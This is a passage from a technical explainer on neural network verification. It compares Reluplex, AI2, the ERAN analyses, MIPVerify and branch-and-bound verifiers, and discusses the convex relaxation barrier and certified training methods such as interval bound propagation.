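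Case splitting may not fully explain why Reluplex proved only 3 properties on one of the two largest networks and none on the other. If the properties at δ = 0.001 really allow only one image, there is nothing to search, because fixing the inputs fixes the phase of every ReLU. Yet Reluplex proved none of these ten properties on the 9×200 network. That would point to crashes or the difficulty of handling such large systems of equations, rather than the number of cases.

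The comparison also counts only proofs. On the 9×200 network, Reluplex disproved some properties and returned counterexamples, which AI2 can't do. AI2 left 15 properties unproved there, and its output doesn't show which of them are false.

False properties are common enough that AI2's inability to disprove them matters. Anderson and colleagues built a tool, Charon, that first looks for a counterexample with a fast attack, then tries a proof with AI2's domains, and divides the input region in two if neither works. Charon disproved the property in 123 of 585 brightening problems (21%) on fully connected networks. AI2 could only have answered "unknown" on these. Reluplex can also find counterexamples, but it disproved only one property on networks of this size.

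The two approaches can work together. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) computed bounds by abstract interpretation and passed them to Reluplex, which can then fix more phases before splitting. The total time for five robustness queries at one input fell from 1,831 to 483 seconds. But on one of those queries, Reluplex alone returned SAT and the combination returned UNSAT, so one of the reported results must be wrong.

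### How far AI2 scales

Gehr and colleagues call AI2 "the first sound and scalable analyzer for deep neural networks". It handled far more units than any earlier tool with comparable guarantees, but the brightening regions are small. In the paper's example, an image of an 8 at the highest level, only 84 of the 784 pixels can change, and each can rise by at most 0.085. Ordinary local robustness with the same δ would let all 784 pixels move up and down. The pixel ranges entering the first layer would then have a combined width at least 18 times as large.

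Singh and colleagues tested this harder property on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, using limits from 0.005 to 0.03 on how much each pixel could change. AI2 was much slower and proved much less than two newer tools, one of them their own. They attribute this to how AI2 handles ReLUs, especially the join, which is both imprecise and slow to compute for zonotopes.

The aircraft networks show the effect of region size even more clearly. Property 1 covers a wide range of positions and speeds, and Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) tested a reimplementation of AI2 on the same property. The reimplementation finished its runs but proved the property for none of the networks, while an exact method proved it for 43. These networks have less than a hundredth as many ReLUs as the convolutional CIFAR-10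 network. So 53,000 neurons is the size of network AI2 can process in an hour, but whether it proves the property depends heavily on the region.

More precise settings also reach their limit sooner. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, the version with 64 zonotopes timed out on every problem for a convolutional network, though there were only 17 such problems and the time limit was shorter than in the original evaluation. They also had no access to the original AI2, so they wrote their own version, but they used the same operations on shapes for both tools they compared.

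Zonotopes themselves have remained useful. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to global robustness.

### Comparing training defences

AI2 can also measure how much a training method improves provable robustness. Gehr and colleagues compared three defences against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes one direction of change for the whole image and takes a single step along it. The images the attack can reach with steps up to a given size lie on a line segment, which is a zonotope with one error term. For 20 random MNIST images, they searched for the longest segment on which AI2 could prove the label stays the same.

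| Training method | Average proved step size |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.026 |
| GSS: adds the single-step attack to the training objective | 0.031 |
| Ensemble: also uses attacks on other networks | 0.042 |
| MMSTV: trains on a stronger attack with several steps | 0.209 |

The network trained with MMSTV had the longest proved segment for all 20 images, and its average segment was eight times as long as the undefended network's. For one image of a 0, the attack made the undefended network classify it as a 9 at a step size of 0.3, while AI2 proved that no step up to 0.3 could make the MMSTV network misclassify it.

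These figures are lower bounds, unlike the minimum distances that Carlini and colleagues measured with Reluplex. A network can score higher because it is more robust or because the shapes AI2 computes for it stay tighter. The adversarially trained network in Carlini and colleagues' study was also easier to verify. In a two-page summary of their work, Gehr and colleagues describe the result as a difference in how easily AI2 can verify the networks. The proofs also cover only one direction of change per image, so a different attack could still succeed with a smaller step.

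## What did ERAN add to AI2?

AI2 handles an unstable ReLU by splitting its shape at zero and joining the parts again, which is slow and adds points that the network can never produce. Its developers at ETH Zurich spent the next few years replacing this step. They collected the results in an open-source toolbox called ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. The user picks one of its analyses for each run:

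- DeepZ keeps AI2's zonotopes but encloses each unstable ReLU in a single sloped band.
- DeepPoly stores two linear bounds for each unit instead of a zonotope.
- GPUPoly runs DeepPoly on a graphics processor.
- RefineZono and RefinePoly start from DeepZ or DeepPoly and tighten the bounds with an optimiser.

All of these are incomplete by default. ERAN also has a complete mode, which passes the bounds from the chosen analysis to an exact optimiser.

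Even in incomplete mode, ERAN searches for an adversarial example whenever a proof fails, so unlike AI2 it can show that some properties are false. It also accepts smooth units, such as sigmoid and tanh, and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. ETH Zurich advises anyone comparing a new verifier with AI2 to use ERAN instead, because ERAN includes AI2's method.

### DeepZ: one band per ReLU

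DeepZ, which Singh and colleagues presented in 2018, leaves the zonotope whole. It adds one new error term for each unstable ReLU.

Let the ReLU's input x range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it. A zonotope is centrally symmetric, so it can't reproduce Planet's triangle. DeepZ uses a band between two parallel lines of slope λ:

λx ≤ y ≤ λx + h

For any slope between 0 and 1, the lower line touches the ReLU's graph at the origin and lies below it everywhere else. The upper line must clear both ends of the graph. At x = u the ReLU is (1 − λ)u above the lower line, and at x = l it is −λl above it, so h has to be at least the larger of the two. A steeper slope reduces the gap at u and increases the gap at l. The narrowest band is therefore the one where the gaps are equal:

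(1 − λ)u = −λl

λ = u/(u − l)

h = −ul/(u − l)

The upper line turns out to be the upper side of Planet's triangle. To write the band as part of a zonotope, DeepZ takes the line halfway up and lets a new error term, between −1 and 1, cover the rest:

y = λx + h/2 + (h/2)ε

For the network that computes |x|, with x between −1 and 1, the input is a single error term ε₁. Both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ and h are both ½:

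ReLU(x) = ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂

ReLU(−x) = −½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₃

In the sum, ε₁ cancels and leaves

y = ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃

which lies between 0 and 1. This is the exact range, and DeepZ finds it with a few additions, without a case split or a linear program.

The band has an area of −ul, twice that of the triangle, and it allows negative outputs. In this example, the first unit's output can be as low as −½ at x = −1. The time per ReLU is proportional to the number of error terms. Larger input regions take longer because they make more ReLUs unstable.

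### The network with 88,500 hidden units

The largest network in the DeepZ experiments classifies MNIST digits and has 88,500 hidden units. Four convolutional layers feed two fully connected layers of 512 units each. These sizes imply about 11 million weights and biases, nearly all of them between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one.

On the first 100 MNIST test images, DeepZ proved local robustness for 97% at δ = 0.1, taking an average of 133 seconds per image. The region of inputs around each image is far larger than those in AI2's brightening test.

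The network was much easier to verify because its developers trained it with DiffAI, a method that runs abstract interpretation during training. DiffAI adjusts the weights until whole regions of inputs, not only individual images, receive the right label. Networks trained this way have relatively few unstable ReLUs, and DeepZ loses precision only on those. On an MNIST network with 3,604 units trained without DiffAI, DeepZ proved only 7% of images robust at δ = 0.12. Training therefore mattered more than size, since that network is about 25 times smaller and the region only slightly wider.

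The share of images DeepZ could prove robust also depended on the size of the region, δ. On a DiffAI-trained network with 34,688 units, it proved 97% of images robust at δ = 0.1, 79% at δ = 0.2 and 37% at δ = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it proved 50% robust for a network with 62,464 units, but at a much smaller δ of 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

### DeepPoly: bounds that lead back to the input

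A year later, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. It gives each unit one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, both written in terms of earlier units, and also stores the unit's lowest and highest values.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is again the upper side of the triangle. The triangle has two lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and DeepPoly keeps only the one that encloses the smaller area, which is y ≥ 0 if u is at most −l and y ≥ x otherwise. If it kept both, a sum of p such units would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, and later layers would have even more.

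DeepPoly bounds a unit's value by replacing the earlier units in its formula with their own bounds, and repeating this until only the network's inputs are left. This is called back-substitution. To compute an upper bound, DeepPoly uses the upper bound of every earlier unit with a positive weight and the lower bound of every earlier unit with a negative weight.

In the |x| network, both ReLUs have a lower bound of 0 and the same upper bounds as in Planet, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Substituting these into the output gives

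0 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

DeepPoly thus gets Planet's result without solving a linear program. If it stopped one step earlier and used each ReLU's highest value, it would get 2.

Back-substitution also helps compare two outputs. In an example from the DeepPoly paper, the first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first output is always larger. But the outputs are p + q + 1 and q, where p and q are ReLU outputs and so are never negative. DeepPoly bounds their difference as if it were another unit. The q cancels, leaving p + 1, which is at least 1.

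DeepPoly's region for a single ReLU is never larger than DeepZ's band. For an input between −1 and 3, DeepPoly's region has area 2 and DeepZ's has area 3, compared with 1.5 for the full triangle. Even so, DeepZ can give tighter bounds for a whole network. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. When x is between −1 and 1, DeepZ's two bands share the term ½ε₁, which cancels, so the output lies between −½ and ½. DeepPoly bounds one unit from above with a slope of ½ and the other from below with a slope of 0, so the terms don't cancel and the bounds are −1 and 1, the same as interval arithmetic gives.

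DeepPoly did clearly better than DeepZ on fully connected networks. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units, it proved 69% of images robust at δ = 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times as fast. The gap was larger for smooth units. On a tanh network, DeepPoly proved 94% of images robust at δ = 0.015, compared with 1% for DeepZ.

On convolutional networks, DeepPoly gained less and took longer, because DeepZ makes better use of the many zero weights. Both tools proved 97% on the network with 88,500 units, but DeepPoly took 400 seconds per image and DeepZ took 133. On the network with 34,688 units, DeepPoly proved 43% at δ = 0.3 compared with DeepZ's 37%, but slightly less than DeepZ at δ = 0.2.

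### Rotating an image

Most proofs about images cover independent changes to each pixel. Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that a network with 610 hidden units gives one image of a 3 the same label when the image is rotated. The proof covers every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, and allows each pixel to change by up to 0.001 before the rotation.

DeepPoly starts from a box of pixel values, but a single box around all the rotated images would also contain many images that no rotation produces. DeepPoly therefore ran once for each of 220 half-degree ranges of angles. To find a tight box for each range, the program divided the range into 300 pieces, used interval arithmetic to bound the pixels for each piece, and enclosed all 300 results in one box.

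| Ranges | Pieces per range | Total time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 seconds | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 seconds | no |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | yes |

The second row shows that computing one box more carefully isn't enough. The result was the first proof of robustness to rotations that blend neighbouring pixels, as ordinary image software does. The proof took eight minutes for one image on a small network, but only one number, the angle, had to be divided. An image with several independent distortions would need many more boxes.

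### RefineZono: tighter bounds from an optimiser

Loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in every later layer looser. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, which runs DeepZ but pauses after a layer to tighten its bounds with a more precise method.

RefineZono uses mixed integer linear programming (MILP) in the early layers. This encodes each ReLU exactly, with a 0-or-1 variable for its phase, and Gurobi can solve the resulting problem. MILP becomes too slow for deeper layers, so RefineZono switches to ordinary linear programs with Planet's triangles. It can use DeepZ alone for the last layers.

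Consider a unit in the second hidden layer whose input is

x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepZ's band for the inner ReLU is too wide, so DeepZ puts this value between −1.5 and 1. The optimiser finds the true minimum, −1. This reduces the area of the unit's own band from 1.5 to 1, and the layers after it benefit as well.

Refining every unit would take too long, so RefineZono ranks the units by the width of their bounds and the size of their outgoing weights, and spends the most time on the highest-ranked ones. It also limits the solver's time on each problem (one second for the fully connected MNIST networks). This is safe because a MILP solver that stops early still returns a valid, though looser, bound. When Singh and colleagues reversed the ranking on one network, RefineZono took about as long but completed two fewer proofs.

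The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each analysis proved robust, and the average time per image in seconds. For the convolutional networks, it also gives the number of units.

| Network | Training | δ | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×100 | DiffAI | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 | 53%, 0.3 | 53%, 381 |
| MNIST, 6×100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 | 47%, 0.2 | 67%, 194 |
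| MNIST, 9×100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 | 44%, 0.3 | 59%, 246 |
| MNIST, 6×200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 | 32%, 0.5 | 39%, 567 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 | 30%, 0.9 | 38%, 826 |
| MNIST, 3,604 | ordinary | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 | 13%, 6.0 | 21%, 748 |
| MNIST, 34,688 | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79%, 7 | 78%, 61 | 80%, 193 |
| MNIST, 88,500 | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97%, 133 | 97%, 400 | 97%, 665 |
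| CIFAR-10, 6×100 | ordinary | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 | 46%, 0.6 | 46%, 765 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,852 | DiffAI | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 | 21%, 20 | 21%, 550 |

RefineZono proved more than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks and the same on the other four. The largest gain was 20 percentage points, on the 6×100 network, where the time rose from 0.2 seconds to more than three minutes. Network size is again a poor guide to difficulty, since the ordinary network with 3,604 units took almost four times as long as the DiffAI-trained one with 34,688.

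### Complete proofs

In complete mode, RefineZono first runs DeepZ on the whole network. If that doesn't prove the property, it encodes the network as one MILP problem, using DeepZ's bounds to tighten the encoding. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 units, this took an average of 28 seconds per image at δ = 0.03. The same approach took 123 seconds with interval bounds and 35 seconds with bounds from linear programs. All three versions verified the network as robust on 85% of the images.

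Singh and colleagues also returned to property 9 of the aircraft networks, which Reluplex had taken almost 28 hours to prove. They divided the input region into 6,300 smaller boxes, and RefineZono proved the property on all of them in 227 seconds. ETH Zurich has since published shorter times for ERAN's complete mode. The table compares these times, in seconds, with Reluplex's on the properties that concern a single network.

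| Property | Reluplex | ERAN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19,355 | 26 |
| 6 | 180,288 | 10 |
| 7 | timed out | 83 |
| 8 | 40,102 | 111 |
| 9 | 99,634 | 9 |
| 10 | 19,944 | 2.1 |

The two teams used different computers, but hardware can't explain most of a difference of about 360 to 18,000 times. ERAN also finished property 7. Dividing the input region works well here because the aircraft networks have only five inputs. Splitting each input's range in half gives 32 boxes for an aircraft network and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

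### Larger networks and ERAN today

GPUPoly gives the same bounds as DeepPoly but computes them in parallel, and skips back-substitution for units whose phase is already certain. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with 967,000 neurons, also trained with DiffAI. The network classified 356 of 1,000 images correctly, and GPUPoly proved 229 of them robust at δ = 8/255, with a median time of 34.5 milliseconds. A network with 558,000 neurons, trained on adversarial examples, classified 823 images correctly. GPUPoly proved 648 of them robust, but at a δ of only 1/500 and with a median time of 397 seconds. That δ is about half of one brightness step in the usual 8-bit format, so the region contains no other 8-bit image.

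ERAN's other extension approximates several ReLUs together, which captures connections between them that a separate triangle for each unit misses. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea, and *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made it faster. On the 9×200 MNIST network at δ = 0.015, PRIMA verified 624 of 950 images, compared with 506 for the earlier version. *PRIMA* calls this network 8×200 because it turned out to have only eight hidden layers. The largest networks tested in *PRIMA* have just over 107,000 neurons, and one of them predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, PRIMA confined the angle to a range averaging 16.5 degrees wide, compared with 19.6 degrees for GPUPoly.

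ERAN entered the field's annual competition in 2021 and took part in nine benchmarks, including the aircraft networks, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). It needed both a fast processor and a fast graphics card, and on the competition's GPU machine one slowed the other. Development seems to have slowed or stopped since then. The newest method in ETH Zurich's description of ERAN is PRIMA, presented at a conference in 2022, and the installation guide still uses Gurobi 9.1.

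The competition has continued, with eight teams taking part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Newer tools still use DeepPoly's approach. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the best entries as converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound, a search that alternates case splits with quickly computed bounds. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, is named after CROWN, a 2018 bound propagation method exactly as precise as DeepPoly.

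## What makes a larger network harder to verify?

Larger networks tend to be harder to verify, though size is a poor guide to how long a proof will take, as RefineZono's results show. They usually have more unstable ReLUs, which multiply the cases a complete verifier may have to search. They often have more layers, and relaxation errors build up from layer to layer, which is the main obstacle for incomplete verifiers. Each step of the computation also takes longer.

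### Unstable ReLUs

A ReLU in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum w·x + b. If every input can move by up to δ from a chosen point x₀, the sum can move by up to δ times the total of the absolute weights. The unit is therefore unstable exactly when

|w·x₀ + b| < δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a unit has 784 weights of size 0.05 and its weighted sum is 1 at the chosen image. Its absolute weights add up to 39.2, so it is unstable for any δ above about 0.026. If it had only five such weights, they would add up to 0.25, and it would be unstable only for δ above 4. Whether a unit is unstable thus depends on the region, the number of inputs and the trained weights. A larger network has more units that can be unstable.

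Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake measured the effect in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) with their complete verifier, MIPVerify. It encodes a network as a mixed integer linear program for Gurobi and creates a 0-or-1 variable only for each unstable ReLU, so its worst-case running time is exponential in their number (*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). To find the stable ReLUs, MIPVerify first uses interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for the ReLUs that remain undecided.

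The table gives averages per MNIST test image at δ = 0.1. "Certified" means the developers trained the network to improve a provable bound on its worst-case error. A subproblem is one linear program in Gurobi's search.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 136 |
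| Convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 8 | 46 |
| Fully connected | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 87 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected | certified | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 312 |

The first two networks have the same layout, but the second has four and a half times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs took the longest of all, nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064.

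The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't explain everything either. The slowest network has slightly fewer of them than the network with 48,064 ReLUs, yet it needed hundreds of times as many subproblems. Tjeng and colleagues found that a second factor is how many of the nine wrong labels the bounds rule out before the search begins. The bounds ruled out an average of 6.9 labels for the larger network and zero for the smaller, slower one.

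Verification time also depends heavily on the region of inputs used to compute the bounds. MIPVerify normally computes its bounds for the small neighbourhood of one image. When it instead computed bounds that hold for every possible image, and imposed the neighbourhood only afterwards, the average time on the first network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds and the number of subproblems from 2 to 650.

### Errors that grow with depth

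An incomplete verifier that never splits pays for unstable ReLUs in precision. The triangle around each one contains false points, and the next layer treats them as real. A layer that copies its input shows how this builds up:

v → ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v)

The result is always v. If a network repeats this layer several times and then subtracts its original input x, which a skip connection carries to the end, the output is 0 for every x.

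For x between −1 and 1, both ReLUs in every layer are unstable. If the value v enters a layer, the two triangles allow the layer to return as much as

(v + 1)/2 if v is at least 0

(3v + 1)/2 if v is negative.

So a layer can turn 0 into ½, and the next can turn ½ into ¾. The true answer is 0, and the table shows the largest output the relaxed network can produce.

| Copying layers | Triangles | Intervals |
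|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 2 |

After ten layers, the triangles have lost most of their advantage over intervals. The same network has 20 unstable ReLUs, but a complete verifier needs only one split, because knowing whether x is at least 0 or at most 0 determines every phase. A network can therefore be hard for a verifier that uses only triangles and easy for a complete one.

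In this example the lower and upper bounds on every unit are exact, so the triangles cause all of the error. In most networks, the bounds also loosen from layer to layer, which adds to the error.

Tjeng and colleagues compared incomplete verifiers with exact answers on small MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. In the maximum norm, the best lower bound that the incomplete verifiers proved on the distance to an adversarial example was less than half the true distance, and the gap was wider for the deeper networks.

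### Comparing the complete verifiers

Published results for Reluplex, Planet and mixed integer programming come from different networks and computers. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* ran all three on the same problems, and Bunel and colleagues later extended the comparison to image classifiers.

Each tool can be described as a form of branch and bound. The property is first rewritten so that it holds exactly when a single output y is always positive. The verifier then keeps a list of subproblems and computes a lower bound on y for each. If the bound is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. If the verifier finds an actual input with a negative y, that input is a counterexample and the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the subproblem and continues. Under this description, Reluplex and Planet differ in how they compute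 bounds and choose what to split.

The researchers then built new versions that changed one of these choices at a time. Every tool had two hours per property, one processor core and 20 GB of memory. A SAT answer counted only if the counterexample was genuine.

Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 149 of 188 properties of the aircraft networks (79.26%) within two hours. The best new version solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and matched Reluplex's result in about a hundredth of the time.

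The winning version splits the range of one input in half. It chooses the input by trying each of the five and estimating which split would improve the bound most. An otherwise identical version that always halves the widest range visited about ten times as many subproblems. Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself.

Bunel and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to recomputing bounds after each split. A version that splits on ReLUs as Planet does, but recomputes all the bounds and triangles each time, did far better than Planet. Recomputing is slow, and the best version averaged 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. It still finished first because it visited so few subproblems.

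Bunel and colleagues mention a flaw in the comparison. Reluplex and Planet solve their linear programs with GLPK, while the new versions use Gurobi, which may be faster. The difference in solvers could account for some of the advantage over the older tools, but not for the smaller number of subproblems or the difference between two versions that both use Gurobi.

The researchers also varied a small network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 units to see what makes a problem hard. Running time increased with more inputs, wider layers and a narrower margin, meaning that the property was only just true or only just false. Most of the methods slowed down on the same problems, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the problems than from any one tool. This conclusion is tentative because the test used only 27 networks.

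The ranking changed on image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues used two MNIST networks, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, and first tested properties that mixed integer programming could settle in 100 seconds. Reluplex and Planet solved none of them within that limit. The branch-and-bound version that recomputes every bound after each split also solved none, because it has to solve linear programs for so many units. The version that had done best on the aircraft networks did poorly too, because it now had to choose which of 784 inputs to split.

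The best results came from a design that needs less computation. It splits on ReLUs, updates the bounds with quick formulas, and scores every unstable ReLU by how much splitting it should help. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores. On the smaller network's hardest properties, mixed integer programming still did slightly better.

Solving a single linear program took 0.17 seconds for the smaller of these two networks and more than 2 seconds for the larger. In an hour, a verifier can therefore solve about 21,000 linear programs for the smaller network but fewer than 1,800 for the larger. This leaves time for far fewer splits on the larger network, even if it needs just as many.

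### The convex relaxation barrier

Incomplete verifiers improved quickly between AI2 and DeepPoly, mostly by fitting tighter shapes around each ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much more this approach could improve them.

The triangle is the smallest convex shape around a single ReLU, so a verifier that uses it for every unit, with the tightest bounds that triangles can give, is at least as precise as any method that relaxes the ReLUs one at a time. DeepZ and DeepPoly approximate this verifier and run faster. Other verifiers work on the dual problem, where they search for the highest provable lower bound on the output instead of the lowest possible output. Salman and colleagues proved that these verifiers are subject to the same limit on precision.

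Computing the limit itself requires solving two linear programs for every hidden unit and one more for each wrong label, for every image. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows results, as percentages of test images, for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three ways. An attack gives a lower limit on how many images have an adversarial example within δ, and each verifier gives an upper limit. The exact solver is MIPVerify, allowed an hour per image, and the fast bound is one Wong and Kolter developed for training.

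| Training | δ | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangles | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

For the adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded on 15.9% of images, but the best triangles could not rule out an adversarial example on 61.6%. The exact solver proved that at most 34.4% of images have one, so at least 27 percentage points of the difference are relaxation error. Some of the rest could be adversarial examples that the attack missed.

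Salman and colleagues ran seven tests on networks trained normally or adversarially. Their figures imply that the best triangle relaxations left 64% to 97% of the gap between the fast bound and the attack open.

They also measured how much an image can change before the network labels it differently, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distance at which the attack changed the label was 1.5 to 5 times the largest distance the verifiers could prove safe. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Ten images is a small sample, but a tighter shape for a single ReLU was clearly not going to close the gap.

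### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies only to verifiers that relax each ReLU separately and never split. In the copying network, ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) always equals v, but the triangle relaxations don't enforce this. Adding the equation as a constraint at each layer makes the bound exact at any depth.

Multi-neuron relaxations, such as ERAN's PRIMA, use constraints that link several ReLUs in this way. They are more precise but take longer to compute, because a layer contains many possible groups of ReLUs. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute such constraints for only a few ReLUs, chosen using the scores that guide splits in branch and bound. They added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks, the new version solved 49% more queries than the basic version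 and took 17% less time.

A verifier can also stay with one ReLU but take account of the separate inputs to its weighted sum. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which allows ½ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the true output is 0. But x₁ is never more than 1, so y can never exceed x₂, and the constraint y ≤ x₂ removes the false point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation for single ReLUs. On networks from the ERAN collection, its fast algorithm did better than the strongest verifier that the barrier allows.

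Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, and each split replaces a triangle with an exact straight line. It still needs good bounds to discard most cases early.

### Training a network to be verifiable

A developer who controls the training can make the network easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. Wong and Kolter introduced one of the first methods for this in 2017. Their method needs a bound that is quick to compute and that training can improve.

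Their bound concerns the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of another. It encloses each unstable ReLU in the same sloped band as DeepZ, with height h. Working backwards from the output, it rewrites the margin in terms of the inputs:

margin ≥ m₀ − δ·(sum of |aᵢ|) − (sum of |cⱼ|hⱼ)

Here m₀ is the margin at the original image when the lower line of each band replaces the ReLU, and the aᵢ are the resulting input coefficients. The last sum covers the unstable ReLUs whose output lowers the margin, and cⱼ is the coefficient of each output. If the bound is positive for every wrong label, the image is provably robust.

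One backward pass computes the bound once the limits l and u are known. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Wong and Kolter compute the loss from this bound instead of from the scores for the unchanged image. Training then favors stable ReLUs, because a stable unit has no band and adds nothing to the last sum.

MIPVerify could handle such large networks because most of their ReLUs were provably stable. The largest was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs, about 360 times as many as an aircraft network. When Tjeng and colleagues tested it at δ = 8/255, an average of 105,590 ReLUs per image were provably stable and 1,906 were not. Verification took an average of 15 seconds per image and timed out on only 0.31% of images.

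However, the network classified only 27.07% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. MIPVerify showed that between 22.40% and 22.71% of the images were classified both correctly and robustly. GPUPoly's largest network classified more images correctly, but GPUPoly proved robustness at the same δ for a similar share. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a smaller network, which had 6,244 ReLUs and was trained for a δ of only 2/255. It classified 60.86% of images correctly and was robust on about half of all images.

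The MNIST results show the trade-off more directly. All four networks in the next table have 4,804 ReLUs, and each was tested at the δ used to train it with Wong and Kolter's method.

| δ | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds per image | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 3.5 | 1.89% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 7.3 | 4.23% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 5.1 | 11.40% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 5.1 | 26.13% |

The number of unstable ReLUs rises by less than half when the region is four times as wide, because training adapted each network to its region. In a fixed network, it would rise much more. The adaptation also raises the share of unchanged digits that the network gets wrong, from about one in 50 to one in four (last column).

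To make verification faster, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues trained networks for ReLU stability, rewarding units whose lower and upper bounds have the same sign. Salman and colleagues note that this speeds up mixed integer programming but makes the network perform worse.

Removing small weights can speed up verification with little increase in error. In the slow network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the output layer's weights to zero. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. When they removed 90% of the hidden layer's weights, verification was faster still, but the error reached 4.93%.

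### Interval training

The most successful certified training methods for ReLU networks now use the loosest bounds, which come from interval bound propagation (IBP). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes how IBP enters the loss. The program uses interval arithmetic to pass a box of inputs through the network, then combines the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for each wrong one.

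Suppose the correct label's score lies between 2 and 5, and the only other label's score lies between 1 and 4. If the scores for the image itself are 3.5 and 2.5, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. Interval training uses the worst case, scores of 2 and 4, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e²), or about 2.13. Training can reduce this loss only by narrowing the intervals or moving them apart.

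Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with looser interval bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. First, tighter relaxations make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. Second, interval training produces networks for which interval bounds are less loose, which partly removes the method's weakness.

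Pure interval training restricts the network so strongly that ordinary accuracy suffers. Newer methods therefore mix it with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on an adversarial example)

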